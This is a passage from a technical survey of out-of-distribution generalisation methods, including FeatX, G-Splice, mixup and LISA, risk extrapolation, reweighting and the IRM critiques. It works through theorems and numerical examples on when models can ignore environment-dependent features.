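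For such features, a suitable encoding solves the problem. If no node has more than nine neighbours, the network can encode the values 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 100. The two sums are then 101 and 20, and each digit shows how many neighbours have a given value. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) gives the general form of this result. It adds that the network must combine the sum with the node's own vector without losing information, and that no encoding makes the mean or the maximum work for all neighbourhoods. The mean fails because it cannot distinguish one neighbour from two identical ones. Theorem 4.2 avoids that difficulty because it compares feature tables on the same graph, where each node keeps the same number of neighbours.

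The theorem lets the variant features take any value in ℝʲ, and neighbourhoods with real-valued features are harder to distinguish. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a network that must distinguish all such neighbourhoods needs as many different ways of combining a node's neighbours as the node has neighbours. A node with 50 neighbours would need 50, for instance their mean, their variance and 48 higher moments. For node-level tasks, Li and colleagues used a standard graph convolutional network, which combines neighbours in only one way, a kind of weighted average. Condition 2 therefore idealises the networks in their experiments.

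### An example with two variant features

Suppose there are two variant features, each ranging from 0 to 5. Two samples share a label but come from different environments, and their variant parts are (1, 0) and (0, 2). These vectors span the plane, since any target (u, v) equals u times the first plus v/2 times the second.

To reach the target (3, 4), FeatX needs weights of 3 and 2. The weight on the first sample is 1 + λ, so λ = 2. The weight on the second is −λ′, so λ′ = −2:

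(1 + 2)·(1, 0) − (−2)·(0, 2) = (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4).

Other draws give other points:

| λ | λ′ | Before wrapping | After wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, −1) | (1.5, 4) |
| 2 | 2 | (3, −4) | (3, 1) |

Draws of −0.5 produce the midpoint of the two samples, which is ordinary interpolation. Whenever λ = λ′, the two weights add to 1, so the point before wrapping lies on the line through the samples. The target (3, 4) is not on that line, and no single augmentation of this pair with λ = λ′ reaches it, even after wrapping. The theorem therefore requires separate draws, although the experiments used equal ones.

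### The proof

The first step of the published proof is an argument that FeatX can reach every value of the variant features, and the second is an argument that a network trained on the generated samples ignores those features.

Let u be any target within the known ranges, and let x₁, …, xⱼ be the variant parts from condition 1. Because they span the space, there are weights such that

u = t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tⱼxⱼ.

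FeatX combines only two samples at a time, so the proof builds this sum in stages:

1. Take x₁ and x₂ from different environments and set λ = t₁ − 1 and λ′ = −t₂. The new sample has the variant part t₁x₁ + t₂x₂.
2. The new sample belongs to a new environment, so FeatX can pair it with x₃, wherever x₃ came from. Setting λ = 0 and λ′ = −t₃ keeps the existing sum and adds t₃x₃.
3. Repeat for the remaining samples. After j − 1 augmentations, the variant part is u.

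If we add a third feature to the example, the variant parts might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the target (3, 4, 2). Combining the first two samples with λ = 2 and λ′ = −2 gives (3, 4, 0). Combining that result with the third sample, using λ = 0 and λ′ = −2, gives (3, 4, 2). Two environments are enough because only the initial pair has to come from different original environments.

The construction still works when features wrap. Each wrap adds a whole number of range lengths to a feature. After the initial pair, λ = 0, so the running sum has weight 1 and these additions remain whole numbers of range lengths. At the end, the generated value and u both lie inside the range and differ by a whole number of range lengths, so they are equal.

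The algorithm draws λ and λ′ at random rather than choosing them to reach a particular point. Li and colleagues reason that a normal distribution can produce any real number, so as n → ∞, FeatX reaches every point at least once.

The rest of the proof concerns the network's predictions on samples that combine the same preserved features, such as the strokes of a particular 3, with every possible value of the variant features. These samples all have the same label, because FeatX copies it. By condition 2 their embeddings all differ, but the well-trained network assigns them the same label. Its prediction therefore stays the same when the variant features change, and Li and colleagues conclude that the prediction is independent of those features. This argument requires "well-trained" to mean that the network labels every generated sample correctly.

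### Why two environments are attractive

The corresponding theorem for IRM, by Arjovsky and colleagues, requires a number of environments that grows with the dimension of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a sharper result for a linear classification model in which some hidden dimensions vary with the environment. If the training environments outnumber these dimensions, every feasible solution to the IRM objective generalises. Otherwise, the best solution uses variant features. With 100 variant dimensions, a learner would therefore need data from 101 hospitals.

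FeatX's requirement grows in the same way, but it concerns the number of samples rather than the number of environments. With 100 variant features, the training data must contain 100 samples whose variant parts are linearly independent, and these can all come from two hospitals. Datasets with thousands of samples are more common than datasets covering a hundred hospitals. The theorem also allows nonlinear networks, for which IRM has no comparable guarantee. FeatX has no invariance penalty, so there is no penalty weight to choose.

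The comparison overstates FeatX's advantage, however, because the two theorems start from different information. IRM has to work out from the environments which directions in the data are variant, and many of the environments it needs are for that task. Theorem 4.2 starts with a set of selected features and guarantees independence from those features only. Li and colleagues say that the prediction is fully invariant if the mask selects all the variant features. A network can still rely on any variant features that the mask misses.

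The IRM theorem also covers inputs that mix invariant and variant features, but a mask can only switch individual input features on or off. FeatX therefore suits tables of node features, where each column has its own meaning, better than raw pixels, where the same values encode both the animal and its background.

### G-Splice and changes in graph structure

Environments can also differ in the structure of their graphs. Li and colleagues consider changes in *size*, the number of nodes, and in *base*, the part of a graph that forms its backbone and has no effect on the label. Chemists call the base of a molecule its scaffold. Multiplying a graph by 1.5 makes no sense, so the companion method, G-Splice, needs its own arithmetic. Adding two graphs means joining them into one. Subtracting G₁ from G₂ means removing from G₂ the largest part that the two have in common. An extrapolated graph is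 then

G = Σ aᵢGᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ(Gⱼ − Gᵢ),

where every aᵢ and bᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

Theorem 3.6 states that this formula can produce graphs larger or smaller than any in the training set, and graphs with more or less complex bases than any in it. The proof is by construction. Joining the largest training graph to another exceeds the maximum size, and extracting part of the smallest goes below the minimum. Joining other graphs to the one with the most complex base makes that base more complex, and extracting only the part that determines the label leaves no base.

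Finding the largest common part of two graphs is too slow in practice, so G-Splice uses a trained network to match nodes with similar embeddings. If two graphs have the same label but come from different environments, the matching parts should be what causes the label. If they come from the same environment but have different labels, the matching parts should belong to the environment. Another network generates edges to connect the chosen pieces. The output can be a causal part alone, a causal part with several environmental parts, or several whole graphs joined together.

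A joined graph also needs a label, and for this Li and colleagues assume *causal additivity*. If a graph consists of the causal parts of G₁ and G₂ plus any environmental parts, then its label is

y = a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂, for some a between 0 and 1.

For example, a positive film review joined to a negative one should have mixed sentiment. G-Splice weights every causal part equally, so it labels two positive reviews joined to one negative review "two-thirds positive".

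Theorem 3.7 states that, under causal additivity, the labels G-Splice assigns are the true ones. But the assumption does not specify the weight a, so the proof approximates it as 1/2 and then applies the rule repeatedly. With three graphs, this gives weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. Exact labels therefore require the stronger assumption that every causal part has equal weight.

Li and colleagues consider causal additivity plausible for sentiment and for artificial graphs whose label depends on a small motif. For molecules, they point out that training on randomly joined molecules gave results similar to or better than training without them. That is indirect evidence, since extra samples can help a network even if some of their labels are wrong. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for every task.

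They also warn that each method introduces variation that the test data may not contain. On the coloured digits, where only a feature changes, adding G-Splice to FeatX removed all of FeatX's gain. They suggest tuning the choice of method, which takes extra computation and, in their experiments, relied on validation data from environments outside the training set. Neither method covers predicting missing edges, another common task on graphs.

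G-Splice can also work with a method that compares environments. In one version, Li and colleagues treat the generated graphs as additional environments and penalise differences in average loss across both the original environments and the new ones.

### Generation without environment labels

FeatX and G-Splice both depend on environment labels, which can be expensive to collect or simply unavailable. Wang, Chang and Lin (2024), in *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation*, propose a method that does without them. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs by removing the noise in small steps. A classifier steers each step towards graphs with a chosen label, while an exploration setting s steers it away from common graphs. The method aims to produce a graph G with label y in proportion to

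p(G, y)^(1 − √s),

where p is the training distribution and s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 0, this is the training distribution itself. Suppose that one kind of graph is 100 times as common as another in training. At s = 0.25 the exponent is 0.5, and the ratio falls to 10. At s = 0.81 it falls to about 1.6.

This change removes the need for a mask, but it also removes the arithmetic that lets FeatX reach specific values outside the training data. A graph with probability zero in training still has probability zero afterwards, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. If the model generates a new graph, it is because its estimate of the training distribution is smoother than the distribution itself.

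Wang and colleagues also tested whether the generated graphs keep the part that determines the label. On artificial graphs, a classifier gave the intended label an average probability above 0.95 at every exploration setting. However, the same classifier had steered the generation. If it had learned to recognise a label by a variant feature, it would give a high probability to a graph that had that feature but lacked the part that determines the label.

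## Other ways to create unseen environments: mixing samples, transforming them, reweighting risks

FeatX needs a mask, which selects the variant features, and a known range for each of those features. Other methods try to create unseen environments from different information. Some mix whole samples, some apply transformations that should leave the label unchanged, and some keep the samples as they are but change their weights.

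### Mixing samples

The best-known mixing method comes from *mixup* (2017) and shares its name. It picks two training samples at random and averages both the inputs and the labels:

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a photograph of a cow and one of a camel become a double exposure with the label "70% cow, 30% camel". The method assumes that the label changes in a straight line between the two samples.

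Mixup treats variant and invariant features alike. In linear regression with squared error, it leaves the solution unchanged, because mixing independent pairs multiplies every variance and covariance, including covariances with the label, by the same factor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, training on mixed samples would still give X₂ a weight of 15/16.

Mixup changes the solution when the relationship is curved, and can make it worse. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example where x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the label is x². An even mix of −1 and 1 gives x = 0 with label 1, although the true label there is 0. Over all pairs, the mixed labels exceed x² by 2/9 on average, so the correct formula no longer minimises the training loss. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that a mixup-trained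 classifier can fail to minimise the error on the original samples, although it succeeds under mild conditions. Neither result concerns new environments.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, keep mixup's formula but restrict the pairs. Their method, LISA, makes two kinds of mixture:

- samples with the same label from different environments, so that the environment's features blend while the label stays fixed;
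- samples with different labels from the same environment, so that the label changes while the environment's features stay fixed.

In the earlier set of 100 photographs, 40 of the 50 cows stand on grass and 40 of the 50 camels stand on sand. The background is the environment, with a greenness of 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The correlation between greenness and "cow" is 0.6, and ordinary mixup doesn't change it. LISA pairs each image with one that has the same label but the other background, so the mixture has a greenness of either λ or 1 − λ. If the distribution of λ is symmetric about 0.5, greenness has the same distribution for cows as for camels and therefore carries no information about the label.

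This works only because the data include ten cows on sand. If every cow stood on grass, no cow could be paired with one from the other environment. The choice of environment labels also matters. Suppose they record the country, with 80% of cows on grass in one country and 90% in the other, and the same percentages of camels on sand. Same-label mixtures across countries then have an average greenness of 0.85 for cows and 0.15 for camels, so the background still predicts the label. Yao and colleagues use the colour itself as the environment label in their version of ColoredMNIST. The environments in Arjovsky and colleagues' original version each contain both colours, so they help the learner much less.

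LISA's theory uses a model with two labels and two environments, where the inputs for each combination follow a Gaussian distribution. The crucial assumption is that both environments have the same noise covariance, Σ, and the same difference, Δ, between the average inputs for the two labels. Changing the environment therefore shifts the inputs by the same amount for both labels. The invariant rule weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹Δ.

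In the pooled data, the gap between the labels, Δ̃, differs from Δ because each label is more common in one of the environments. Suppose each photograph provides measurements of shape and greenness, each with a noise variance of 1. The animals differ by one unit in shape, and the backgrounds by one unit in greenness. Then Δ = (1, 0), but Δ̃ = (1, 0.6). Least squares on the pooled data gives greenness about half as much weight as shape, whereas same-label mixing gives it none.

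Yao and colleagues prove that if Δ and Δ̃ point in sufficiently different directions, LISA has a lower error than ordinary training or mixup on the worst combination of label and environment, apart from a term that vanishes as the sample grows. A second theorem extends this to a new environment with the same Δ and Σ, if its shift meets further conditions. But the required difference in direction depends on a constant whose value they do not give, so a user cannot check whether a dataset qualifies. The theorems also require the labels to overlap considerably; when λ is uniform, Δ̃ can be at most about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise.

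### Mixing and shifting representations

Averaging pixels produces double exposures, and averaging words produces nothing meaningful. The alternative is to average the representations that a network computes:

z_new = λΦ(x₁) + (1 − λ)Φ(x₂).

Yao and colleagues suggest this for text, using representations from a pretrained language model. If the two samples come from different environments, the points between them are meant to represent plausible intermediate environments.

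Interpolating between samples with the same label adds little if the final classifier is linear. The region it labels "cow" is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. If the classifier labels both original samples correctly, it also labels every mixture of them correctly. The mixtures can still affect the classifier's confidence and how the network arranges its representations, but unlike extrapolated points, they cannot reveal a mistake that the original samples did not.

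Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, shift representations instead of averaging them. Their method, Vicinal IRM, computes

z_new = z + d × ξ,

and keeps the original label. Here ξ is a random shift from a learned distribution that all environments share, and d is a random list of zeros and ones that selects which features to shift. Zhu and colleagues shift each feature with a probability of 0.8. They choose at random because they consider it difficult to tell variant features from invariant ones within IRM. They then combine the shifted samples with a penalty that compares environments.

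The method depends on the shifts preserving the label. To encourage this, Zhu and colleagues train the shift generator and the classifier together so that the classifier still predicts the original label after the shift. But if the classifier relies on greenness, the generator can achieve this by leaving greenness almost unchanged, even though greenness is the feature that most needs to vary.

Their theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, a measure of how easily a family of classifiers can fit random labels. With m original samples, the bound is √(B²/m), where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With n augmented samples and k features, it is √((B² + k)/n). If B² and k are both 500 and each of 1,000 samples yields ten shifted copies, the bound falls from about 0.71 to 0.32. However, this measure is linked to error on new data only when the samples are independent,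 and ten copies of one photograph are not. The theorem also does not guarantee that the classifier ignores variant features or works in a new environment.

### Transformations as simulated interventions

A user who knows how to change the background without changing the animal has no need to mix samples. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe when such an edit can replace a real experiment. In their model, the environment causes some features of the image, h_d, and the label causes others, h_y. A process f then combines them into the image. An augmentation simulates an intervention if

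aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means setting the environment's features by hand. In other words, editing the photograph must give the same result as changing the scene before taking it. Repainting grass as sand can meet this condition, but painting over the camel's hump cannot.

The strength of the edit also matters. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel. Adding a random angle drawn evenly from the full circle makes the new hue independent of the old one, and therefore of the label. Adding at most ten degrees leaves a red digit roughly red, so the colour still predicts the label. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an augmentation may damage features caused by the label, and that users usually cannot verify that it changes all the environment's features. They argue that it can still help if it removes more misleading than useful information.

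*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) addresses partial coverage in linear Gaussian systems with unlimited data. Let f now be the function through which the inputs cause the outcome. An augmentation is *outcome-invariant* if it never changes the value of f. The paper proves that regression on data from such an augmentation is never further from f than ordinary regression. It is strictly closer if and only if the augmentation perturbs a direction in which the inputs are correlated with the part of the outcome that f does not explain.

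In the three-variable example, f is simply X₁, so adding noise to X₂ is outcome-invariant. In the environment with σ² = 10, adding noise with variance v changes the weight on X₂ from 10/11 to

10/(11 + v).

The weight on X₂ is 0.91 without added noise, 0.48 when v = 10, and 0.09 when v = 100. It never reaches zero for any finite v. This method needs only one environment, whereas IRM needed two, but the user has to know in advance that X₂ has no effect on Y.

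Akbar and colleagues also propose a stronger version, which adds a penalty on how much the predictions vary with the augmentation. For a given setting α, it minimises the error under the worst perturbation of a limited size. In this example, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the added noise by 1 + 1/α. With v = 10 and α = 0.1, the effective variance is 110 and the weight on X₂ falls to 0.08.

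### How many transformations are enough

If a model must ignore every background, a user might expect to need every possible change of background. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, prove that a much smaller set can be enough. They assume that

Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the causal feature, such as the animal's shape, and the noise η is independent of it. The functions g and m and the distribution of η are the same in every environment. A transformation T is a *causal invariant transformation* if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input. The user does not need a formula for g. People cannot say which function of the pixels represents a cow's outline, but they know that replacing the background does not change it.

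A set of these transformations is a *causal essential set* if, for any two inputs with the same causal feature, some finite sequence of transformations from the set turns one into the other. For ten backgrounds, a single transformation that turns each background into the next, and the tenth into the first, is enough if nothing else varies. The theorem states that a learner obtains the best predictor based on g(X) by minimising the error in one environment, subject to

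h(T(x)) = h(x) for every T in the set.

The central step of the proof uses a chain of transformations that connects any two inputs with the same causal feature. The prediction stays the same at each link, so it is the same for both inputs and can depend only on g(X). Minimising the training error then selects the best such predictor. Another of their theorems states that this predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments that follow the model.

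The requirement that any two such inputs be connected is hard to meet. Flipping and rotating photographs cannot turn grass into sand, so a model can be invariant to both and still rely on grass. Real photographs also differ in lighting, camera and the animal's position, and the transformations have to cover all of these. The assumption about g excludes some problems. In the earlier retinopathy example, the probability of disease given the visible sign depended on the clinic, so no fixed m and η could describe both clinics. Finally, a single environment provides no information about causal features that never occur in it.

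In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a penalty. Their algorithm, RICE, minimises

average loss + λ₀ × average of the largest D(h(x), h(T(x))) over the available transformations,

where D measures the difference between two predictions. This comparison asks more of the model than simply adding transformed samples to the training set. A classifier can label both versions of a photograph correctly while being much more confident about one of them, and RICE penalises that difference. When nobody can specify the transformations, they train an image-translation network to convert pictures from one environment's style to another's. The theorem then applies only if those learned translations preserve the causal feature and form an essential set.

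*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) gives a related guarantee that requires no labels. It assumes that a smooth, invertible process generates each input from two groups of hidden variables, *content* c and *style* s. An augmentation keeps c and changes s. The learner trains an encoder Φ on pairs of original and augmented inputs, x and x′, by minimising

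E‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² − H(Φ(x)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. The first term penalises any difference that a change of style causes. The entropy term stops the encoder from giving every input the same representation. If the representation has as many dimensions as there are content variables, and the augmentations vary every style variable, the result is an invertible function of the content alone. The theorem allows style to depend on content, just as camels appear more often on sand.

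In this theorem, content is defined as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. If they never alter the background, it counts as content and the encoder keeps it. A classifier trained on the representation can still rely on the background.

Varying everything that differs between environments can also be a mistake. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) considers wildlife cameras, where the background depends on the location but also indicates the habitat, which helps to predict the species. The paper divides environment-dependent features into *robust* ones, which still predict the label in new environments, and *spurious* ones. A *targeted* augmentation randomises only the spurious ones. For example, it can paste an animal onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species, which changes the location but usually keeps a plausible habitat.

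The theory covers linear regression. Without augmentation, the number of training environments needed grows with the number of features that depend on the environment. With targeted augmentation, it grows with the number of those features that are robust, multiplied by a logarithm of the total number that depend on the environment. The difference can be large if, for example, 100 features depend on the environment and only five of them are robust. Randomising all 100 would remove the dependence on the environment but also discard the five useful features, so the user has to know which features change between environments and which of those will remain useful.

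### Extrapolating risks

Risk extrapolation, or REx, creates no samples at all. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) starts from the fact that a model's risk is linear in the data distribution. A mixture of 30% of one environment and 70% of another therefore has a risk of 0.3R₁ + 0.7R₂. Robust training considers only such mixtures. REx also allows negative weights, which correspond to environments beyond the observed ones. With m environments and a minimum weight of λ_min, it minimises

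max Σₑ λₑRₑ, where the weights add to 1 and each is at least λ_min,

which equals (1 − m·λ_min) × (largest risk) + λ_min × (sum of the risks).

Suppose a model has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in two environments, and the minimum weight is −1. The largest value comes from putting a weight of 2 on the worse environment and −1 on the better one:

2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The formula gives the same result, since 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6. Another model with a risk of 0.45 in both environments has a value of 0.45 for any choice of weights. REx therefore selects the second model, although it has a higher risk than the first in both environments. Robust training selects the first because the larger of its two risks is only 0.4.

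ColoredMNIST shows why this preference can make sense. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Nothing else changes, so the test distribution is exactly eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%). A rule that follows colour has training errors of 0.2 and 0.1, and the same weights give its test error, 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. However, swapping the weights would require colour to match the label 160% of the time. REx therefore also protects against impossible "environments" with negative probabilities.

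As λ_min goes to minus infinity, REx requires equal risks in all environments. A smoother version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σₑ Rₑ.

With β = 100, the model with risks of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 1.6, and the one with equal risks of 0.45 scores 0.9.

The paper proves that equal risks can identify the causes of Y. The proof requires that the inputs include all of those causes, that the environments come from interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally noisy in every environment. In a linear system, three different interventions on each input are enough, or 30 interventions for ten inputs. Three are enough because any incorrect set of weights gives equal risks only where a quadratic equation holds, which has at most two solutions.

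The assumption of equal noise is essential. It does not hold in the original three-variable example, where the invariant rule, X₁, has unequal risks of 10 and 20. For a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂, the risk is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

This risk is the same in both environments only if b = 1 and a = 0. Strict risk extrapolation therefore chooses X₂ alone, with a risk of 1 in each environment, even though X₂ is the variant feature. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the method performs poorly when noise differs between environments, because risk can be higher either because the model is inadequate or because the labels are harder to predict.

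### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply the same idea to the gradient penalty of IRMv1. They argue that this penalty offers little protection when the training environments are similar. They prove that if a model's training risk is low enough, the penalty is also small, whichever features the model uses.

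The penalty cannot be extrapolated directly, because it averages the gradient over an environment and then squares the result, which makes it nonlinear in the distribution. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order:

Jₑ = E[ |∇_w ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) at w = 1|² ],

where ℓ is the loss on one sample. Jₑ is linear in the distribution and is never smaller than the original penalty. They then replace the risks in REx's formula with these penalties, giving

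(1 − m·α_min) × (largest Jₑ) + α_min × (sum of the Jₑ),

where α_min is the lowest weight allowed. A second version uses the variance of the Jₑ plus their sum.

When the labels are noisy, Jₑ does not vanish for an invariant predictor as the original penalty does, because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. In the three-variable example, the original penalty is 0 for X₁ and 4 for X₂ in both environments, so it favours the invariant feature, X₁. Jₑ in the two environments is 400 and 1,600 for X₁ but only 92 and 172 for X₂, so both new penalties favour the variant feature. The lemma that justifies replacing the original penalty proves only that Jₑ is an upper bound on it, and this bound can be very loose.

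### Reweighting a single dataset

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (October 2026), Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues study what a learner can do with only one environment. They create others by giving each sample a weight w(X) that depends on its inputs but not its label. This changes how common each input is but leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged.

The causal assumption is Y = g₀(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The average squared error of g₀ is then the same whether its prediction is high or low, so reweighting based on its predictions cannot change its risk. For other predictors, such reweighting often does change the risk. For example, if a model's mean squared error is 1 for the lower half of its predictions and 3 for the upper half, its overall risk is 2, but giving all the weight to the upper half raises it to 3.

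Instead of trying every set of weights, Yang and colleagues check each threshold s on the prediction g(X). They compare the total error below the threshold with what a constant error rate would produce:

T(g) = average over s of ( E[error × 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − risk × P(g(X) ≤ s) )²,

where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model in the example has a penalty of 1/12, and a model with constant error has a penalty of zero. They prove that the risk plus λ·T(g) equals the worst-case risk over a family of reweightings, minus a cost that grows with the size of the reweighting. As in REx, some of the weights can be negative.

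This robustness guarantee holds even if the learner does not find g₀. Identifying g₀ also requires the assumption that no predictor with constant error makes predictions correlated with ε. This assumption fails when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and the causal function differs from ordinary regression. In the three-variable example with σ² = 10, the regression with weights 1/11 and 10/11 leaves an error that is independent of both inputs. Its penalty is therefore zero and its risk is lower than that of X₁, so the method selects it for every λ. It is impossible to tell from a single dataset whether the assumption holds. When several environments are available, Yang and colleagues apply the penalty within each one and add a method that compares risks across environments.

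Reweighting cannot produce feature values that are absent from the training data. The new probability of a feature value is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the training samples that have it, so if no sample has it, the sum is zero, whether the weights are positive or negative. Reweighting red and green digits can reverse the relationship between colour and label, as in the ColoredMNIST test, but it cannot produce a blue digit. In the coloured graphs from Gui and colleagues, where the test colour is new, no combination of the training risks equals the risk on that colour. A new value has to come from mixing or extrapolating features, or from a transformation already known to be valid.

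### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Labels | Environment labels | Valid transformations | Feature ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatX | Yes | Yes | Replaced by a mask, which it learns | Yes |
| Mixup | Yes | No | No | No |
| LISA | Yes | Yes, ideally recording the variant feature itself | No | No |
| Latent interpolation across environments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vicinal IRM | Yes | Yes | No; it learns the shifts | No |
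| Simulated interventions | Yes | Only to help choose an augmentation | Yes | Enough to set the strength of the edit |
| Outcome-invariant augmentation | Yes | No | Yes | Enough to set the strength of the perturbation |
| Causal invariant transformations | Yes | Only if it learns the transformations | Yes, enough to connect all inputs with the same causal feature | No |
| Content–style separation | No | No | Yes, varying every style variable | No, but it needs the number of content variables |
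| Targeted augmentation | Yes | Depends on the augmentation | Yes, sparing the robust features | No |
| Risk and penalty extrapolation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting by prediction | Yes | No | No | No |

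## The sceptical case: several predictors can look invariant on the same data

Methods that compare environments use the differences between them to identify invariant features. Sceptics argue that the environments a learner can realistically collect rarely differ enough for this. They support this by constructing cases in which a predictor that uses variant features passes the same test as one that uses only invariant features.

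### Pooled data without environment labels

Environment labels are often missing, and some methods try to infer the environments from the pooled inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a small example of why this cannot work in general. Digits have a shape and a colour, each of which may or may not match a binary label, and the pool has equal shares from two environments. Two different processes could have produced it:

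- Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

In both cases, both features match the label in 63.75% of the pool, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The invariant feature is shape in one case and colour in the other, but the pools are identical, so no algorithm given only the pool can determine which process produced it.

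Lin and colleagues built both datasets from handwritten digits. The colour-variant version is ColoredMNIST. In each test environment, the variant feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training and IRM with environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which uses an ordinarily trained model to guess the environments:

| Method | Given environment labels | Test accuracy, colour variant | Test accuracy, shape variant |
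|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that ordinary training relies mainly on the variant feature. That is true of ColoredMNIST, but in the other dataset ordinary training relies mainly on colour, which is invariant there.

The paper's general theorem is that any such pooled distribution could also have come from a process with different invariant features. This holds because a joint distribution can be built up in any order. One process draws the shape, then the label given the shape, then the colour. Another can produce exactly the same pooled distribution by drawing the colour, then the label given the colour, then the shape given both.

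Lin and colleagues suggest using side information, such as the date or location of each sample, to divide the pool into environments. They look for the division that makes the variant features look as unstable as possible. The side information must be chosen carefully. Dividing the animal photographs by label, for instance, would make even shape look unstable, because one group would contain only cows and the other only camels.

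### Too few environments, or too similar

Environment labels help only if the environments differ in the right ways. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model in which the label shifts the variant features:

X_variant = μₑY + noise.

Here μₑ lists the size of the shift for each variant feature in environment e. Nothing else changes between environments in this model, so if μₑ is the same in every environment, the environments are identical. The learner then cannot identify the invariant features, however many samples it has.

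If μₑ does vary, the invariant features are identifiable, apart from rare coincidences, when the differences between the μₑ span all the variant dimensions. E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, so 100 variant dimensions require 101 environments. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough when the variation has a simpler structure.

The learner also needs more data when the environments differ less. Under further regularity conditions, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are, so halving γ quadruples the data required. In one simulation, the learner correctly selected 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6.

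IRM also needs more environments than variant dimensions, as the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues showed. Their model generates data as follows:

1. Draw a label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. Draw the invariant features from a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
3. Draw the variant features from a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment.
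4. Combine the two groups into the observed input with a function f that loses no information.

When f is linear and there are too few environments, the proof constructs a combination of variant features that looks invariant. In this model, if a feature has mean ±m and variance v, the best classifier gives it a weight of 2m/v. To look invariant, the combination must therefore have the same ratio of mean to variance in every training environment.

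Suppose there are two variant features, z₁ and z₂, and two environments:

| Environment | Means of z₁ and z₂ when y = 1 | Variance of each | Best weight on z₁ alone | Best weight on z₂ alone | Best weight on 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 and 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each variant feature looks unstable on its own, but the combination has the same best weight in both environments and so satisfies IRM's constraint. When the labels are equally common, the combination predicts the label correctly about 84% of the time in the first environment and 92% in the second. If the only invariant feature has mean ±0.5 and variance 1, that feature predicts correctly 69% of the time, so the combination scores better under IRM's objective. In a new environment where the variant features have the same means as in the first but with the signs reversed,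 the combination is correct 16% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant while using no invariant features. Such a predictor exists whenever there are no more environments than variant dimensions and the environments' means are linearly independent. It beats the best invariant predictor in every environment where its combination of variant features is informative enough.

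A third environment would almost certainly show that the combination is not invariant, since that environment's ratio of mean to variance would match the other two only by coincidence. In general, the combination has one adjustable weight per variant feature, and each environment imposes one equation. With 100 variant dimensions and three environments, a representation can keep 98 independent combinations of variant features and still satisfy the constraint. The original IRM theorem gave a sufficient number of environments but did not establish what happens with fewer.

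### Why IRMv1 allows predictors that IRM rejects

Both of those results concern environments that contain too little information. Kamath and colleagues found a problem that remains even when the environments contain enough. It comes from simplifying IRM into IRMv1, which checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error.

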